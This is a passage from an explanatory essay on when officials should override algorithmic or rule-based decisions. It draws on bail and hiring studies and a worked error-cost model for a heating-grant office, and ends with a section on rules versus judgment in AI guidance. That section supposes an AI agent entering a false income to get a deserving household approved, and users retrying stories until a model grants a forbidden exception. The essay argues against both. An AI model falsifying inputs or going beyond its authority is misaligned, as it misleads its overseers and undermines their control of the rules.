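The better judges overrode about as often as the others, and for defendants who looked similar on paper. In a survey, the better judges gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and ability to pay, while the weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also overreacted to vivid cases. After one of them heard that an unrelated defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, that judge's release rate fell, by as much as about 12 percentage points according to a chart in NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024).

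The estimates for individual judges were generally too imprecise to identify the best judges reliably and let only them override. A benefits office with a handful of reviewers would have even less data, so teaching reviewers which facts matter is more practical. The judges also had little chance to discover an unusual fact that would justify an override, since they usually decided from a written report before the hearing, which rarely lasted even five minutes. Angelova and colleagues published the study in the *Review of Economic Studies* in 2025.

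Managers who overrule a hiring test have a similar record. In *Discretion in Hiring*, Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015) studied 15 firms that tested applicants for low-skilled service jobs and rated them green, yellow or red. Managers could ignore the ratings, and the researchers counted an exception whenever a manager hired a yellow applicant over an available green one, or a red applicant over either. Their data covered 445 managers and about 91,000 hires made after testing began. The median worker stayed 99 days, and the firms wanted people who would stay longer. Managers who made more exceptions hired people who left sooner, even after the researchers accounted for the ratings of the available applicants.

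This evidence is weaker than the bail study's, because nothing like random assignment determined who made exceptions. Hoffman and colleagues also couldn't see job offers, so a manager whose green applicants all turned the job down would appear to have made exceptions. The researchers discuss both problems and try to limit them.

Officials also avoid some overrides because following the recommendation is safer for them. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, used a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in some cases but not others. A lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in borderline cases. The results suggest that a recommendation changes the personal consequences of a decision for the judge, perhaps because a judge who followed it has someone else to blame. An office that punishes officials only for exceptions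 that go wrong can therefore expect too few exceptions, whereas Meehl worried about too many.

### What these studies leave open

The bail study judged overrides by the outcome the algorithm was built to predict, which is fair because the law gave the judges the same aim. The hiring test is a less clear case. It predicted how long people stayed, but workers with different ratings produced about the same output per hour. A manager who picked fast workers would look bad if the researchers counted only length of stay. Hoffman and colleagues also checked output where they had the data, for roughly a quarter of hires, and found no sign that exceptions raised it.

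The heating grant is different because the model learned to predict the result of an income test. If the city scored its reviewers by how often they agreed with that test, every justified exception would count as a mistake. The bail results are a strong argument against overriding a score that predicts the right outcome, but a much weaker one when the score was trained on the wrong outcome and the reviewer knows a fact it leaves out. Before relying on the bail results, the city needs the estimate of wrong refusals it would get from random home visits.

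### Working out whether review will help

Suppose the city refuses 1,000 households, and 40 of those refusals are wrong. A reviewer catches 70% of the wrong refusals but also grants 5% of the cases the city was right to refuse.

| Files reviewed | Wrong refusals among them | Corrected | New errors | Total errors afterward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 40 |
| All 1,000 | 40 | 28 | 48 | 60 |
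| Only 100 appeals, 35 of them justified | 35 | about 25 | about 3 | about 19 |

The reviewer is equally skilled in every row. Reviewing everything does harm because there are 24 correct refusals for every wrong one, so even a 5% error rate introduces more mistakes than the review corrects.

To generalize this, let q be the share of reviewed refusals that are wrong, s the share of those that the reviewer catches, and f the share of correct refusals that the reviewer mistakenly overturns. If a wrong refusal does harm C_refuse and a wrong grant does harm C_grant, review helps when

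q × s × C_refuse > (1 − q) × f × C_grant

The left side is the average harm that review removes per file, and the right side is the harm it adds. (The cost of the reviewer's time also belongs on the right.) Dividing through gives

q / (1 − q) > (f / s) × (C_grant / C_refuse)

If both errors are equally bad, the right side is 0.05/0.70, or 1/14, so review helps when more than one refusal in 15 (6.7%) is wrong. Review therefore helps for appealed refusals, of which 35% are wrong, but not for the full set of refusals, of which 4% are wrong. Schauer makes the same comparison in words, weighing the frequency and harm of a rule's mistakes against the frequency and harm of mistakes made by the people who would correct it.

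The two errors are rarely equally bad. If leaving a household cold does twice as much harm as paying a grant by mistake, the threshold drops to 3.4%, and reviewing all the refusals becomes better than reviewing none, but is still worse than reviewing only the appeals. The 900 households that did not appeal include just five wrong refusals, so reviewing them would correct three or four errors and add about 45. That would be worthwhile only if a wrong refusal were about 13 times as bad as a wrong grant. The city should therefore apply the condition separately to each group of files it considers adding.

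In the example, 35 of the 40 wrongly refused households appeal, which is optimistic because few people appeal in practice. If only five did, the city would have to look for other groups in which wrong refusals are common. Suppose 60 of the households that did not appeal live in leaky homes with electric heaters, and the city was wrong to refuse 20 of them. Reviewing those 60 files would correct 14 errors and introduce two new ones.

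In the hill district, the same reviewer should check every refusal. The model wrongly refused 3,000 households there and correctly refused at most 4,000, so at least 43% of its refusals are wrong. A full review would correct 2,100 of the wrong refusals and add at most 200 errors. With so many errors of one kind, though, changing the rule would be cheaper, as Kaplow's comparison of costs suggests.

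### How much proof to ask for

The city can also change how readily a reviewer makes exceptions. Suppose it demands documents, such as an energy survey, and the reviewer then catches only 50% of wrong refusals but mistakenly overturns only 1% of correct ones. If the reviewer checks all 1,000 files, total errors fall from 60 to about 30. If the reviewer checks only the appeals, errors rise from about 19 to about 23, because the stricter standard turns away more deserving households than undeserving ones. A strong presumption in favor of the proxy therefore makes sense when a reviewer searches through ordinary files, and a weaker one makes sense when the reviewer sees only households that chose to appeal.

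The same reasoning works for a single file. With the original reviewer, a verdict of "wrongly refused" is 14 times as likely for a household that deserves the grant as for one that doesn't. Among all the refusals, the odds that a given household deserves it start at 40 to 960. After the verdict they are 560 to 960, so the chance that the reviewer is right is only 37%. Among the appeals, the chance is 88%. The city should override the proxy when the chance that the refusal is wrong exceeds

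C_grant / (C_grant + C_refuse)

which is 50% if the errors are equally bad and 25% if a wrong refusal is three times as bad.

A fact counts as a "broken leg" if it is so much more common among wrong refusals than correct ones that the starting odds of a wrong refusal hardly matter. An inspector's finding that the teacher would have to spend half of each month's income to keep the house at 16°C could qualify. A persuasive letter does not, because people who can afford heating write those too. The councilors should decide how much weight to give wrong refusals relative to wrong approvals, since a reviewer who chooses that ratio is in effect rewriting the rule.

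### Rules and judgment in guidance for AI models

Developers make a similar choice when they tell an AI model how to behave. eWeek's *Microsoft CEO Claude Consciousness Speculation ‘Dangerous’* explains that Anthropic trains Claude with a document it calls a constitution, which shapes how the chatbot acts and describes itself. In the January 2026 version, Anthropic generally prefers good values and judgment to strict rules, because rules fail in situations nobody foresaw. It accepts that rules are more predictable and harder to talk a model out of, and it keeps a short list of absolute prohibitions.

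Anthropic also argues that training a model to follow a narrow rule could affect its behavior elsewhere, a risk with no close parallel in a benefits office. If developers train a model to recommend professional help in every emotional conversation, even when this doesn't serve the person, the model may learn more broadly that protecting itself from blame matters more than helping.

Microsoft's draft leans the other way. *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026) describes a 37-page code meant to guide the company's models from 2027. The draft ranks human control above finishing a task, according to the trade magazine *THE Journal*, and requires a model to fail a task rather than work around the rules.

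An AI agent that processes heating grants and receives the teacher's photograph of a damp wall could get the grant approved by entering an income of €19,999. Microsoft's clause forbids this, and Schauer's argument about power supports the clause, because the agent has no authority to revise the limit even if it is right about the teacher. But the agent can fail the task and still tell an official what the photograph shows. If it fails silently, or if nobody looks at failed tasks, the clause only enforces the proxy.

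A model with good judgment would probably also refer the case to an official, so the two approaches often lead to the same action. They are more likely to differ when nobody is available to ask and failing the task would cause harm.

The condition for useful review also applies to a model that may make its own exceptions, but the model's error rate can change quickly. People who want something forbidden can try different stories until the model accepts one, then share it. If that raised the rate of unjustified exceptions from 5% to 50%, the model's exceptions would do more good than harm only if the rule were wrong in more than 42% of cases, up from 6.7%. This favors firm rules where users have a motive to lie and mistakes are serious. The case for judgment is stronger in ordinary emotional conversations, where few people have a motive to lie and a rigid reply can hurt.

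Developers can measure much of this before choosing. They could collect tasks that a rule blocks, including some from people paid to deceive the model, and have experts decide which ones the rule should have allowed. They could then let the model make exceptions in a test environment and count how many were justified.
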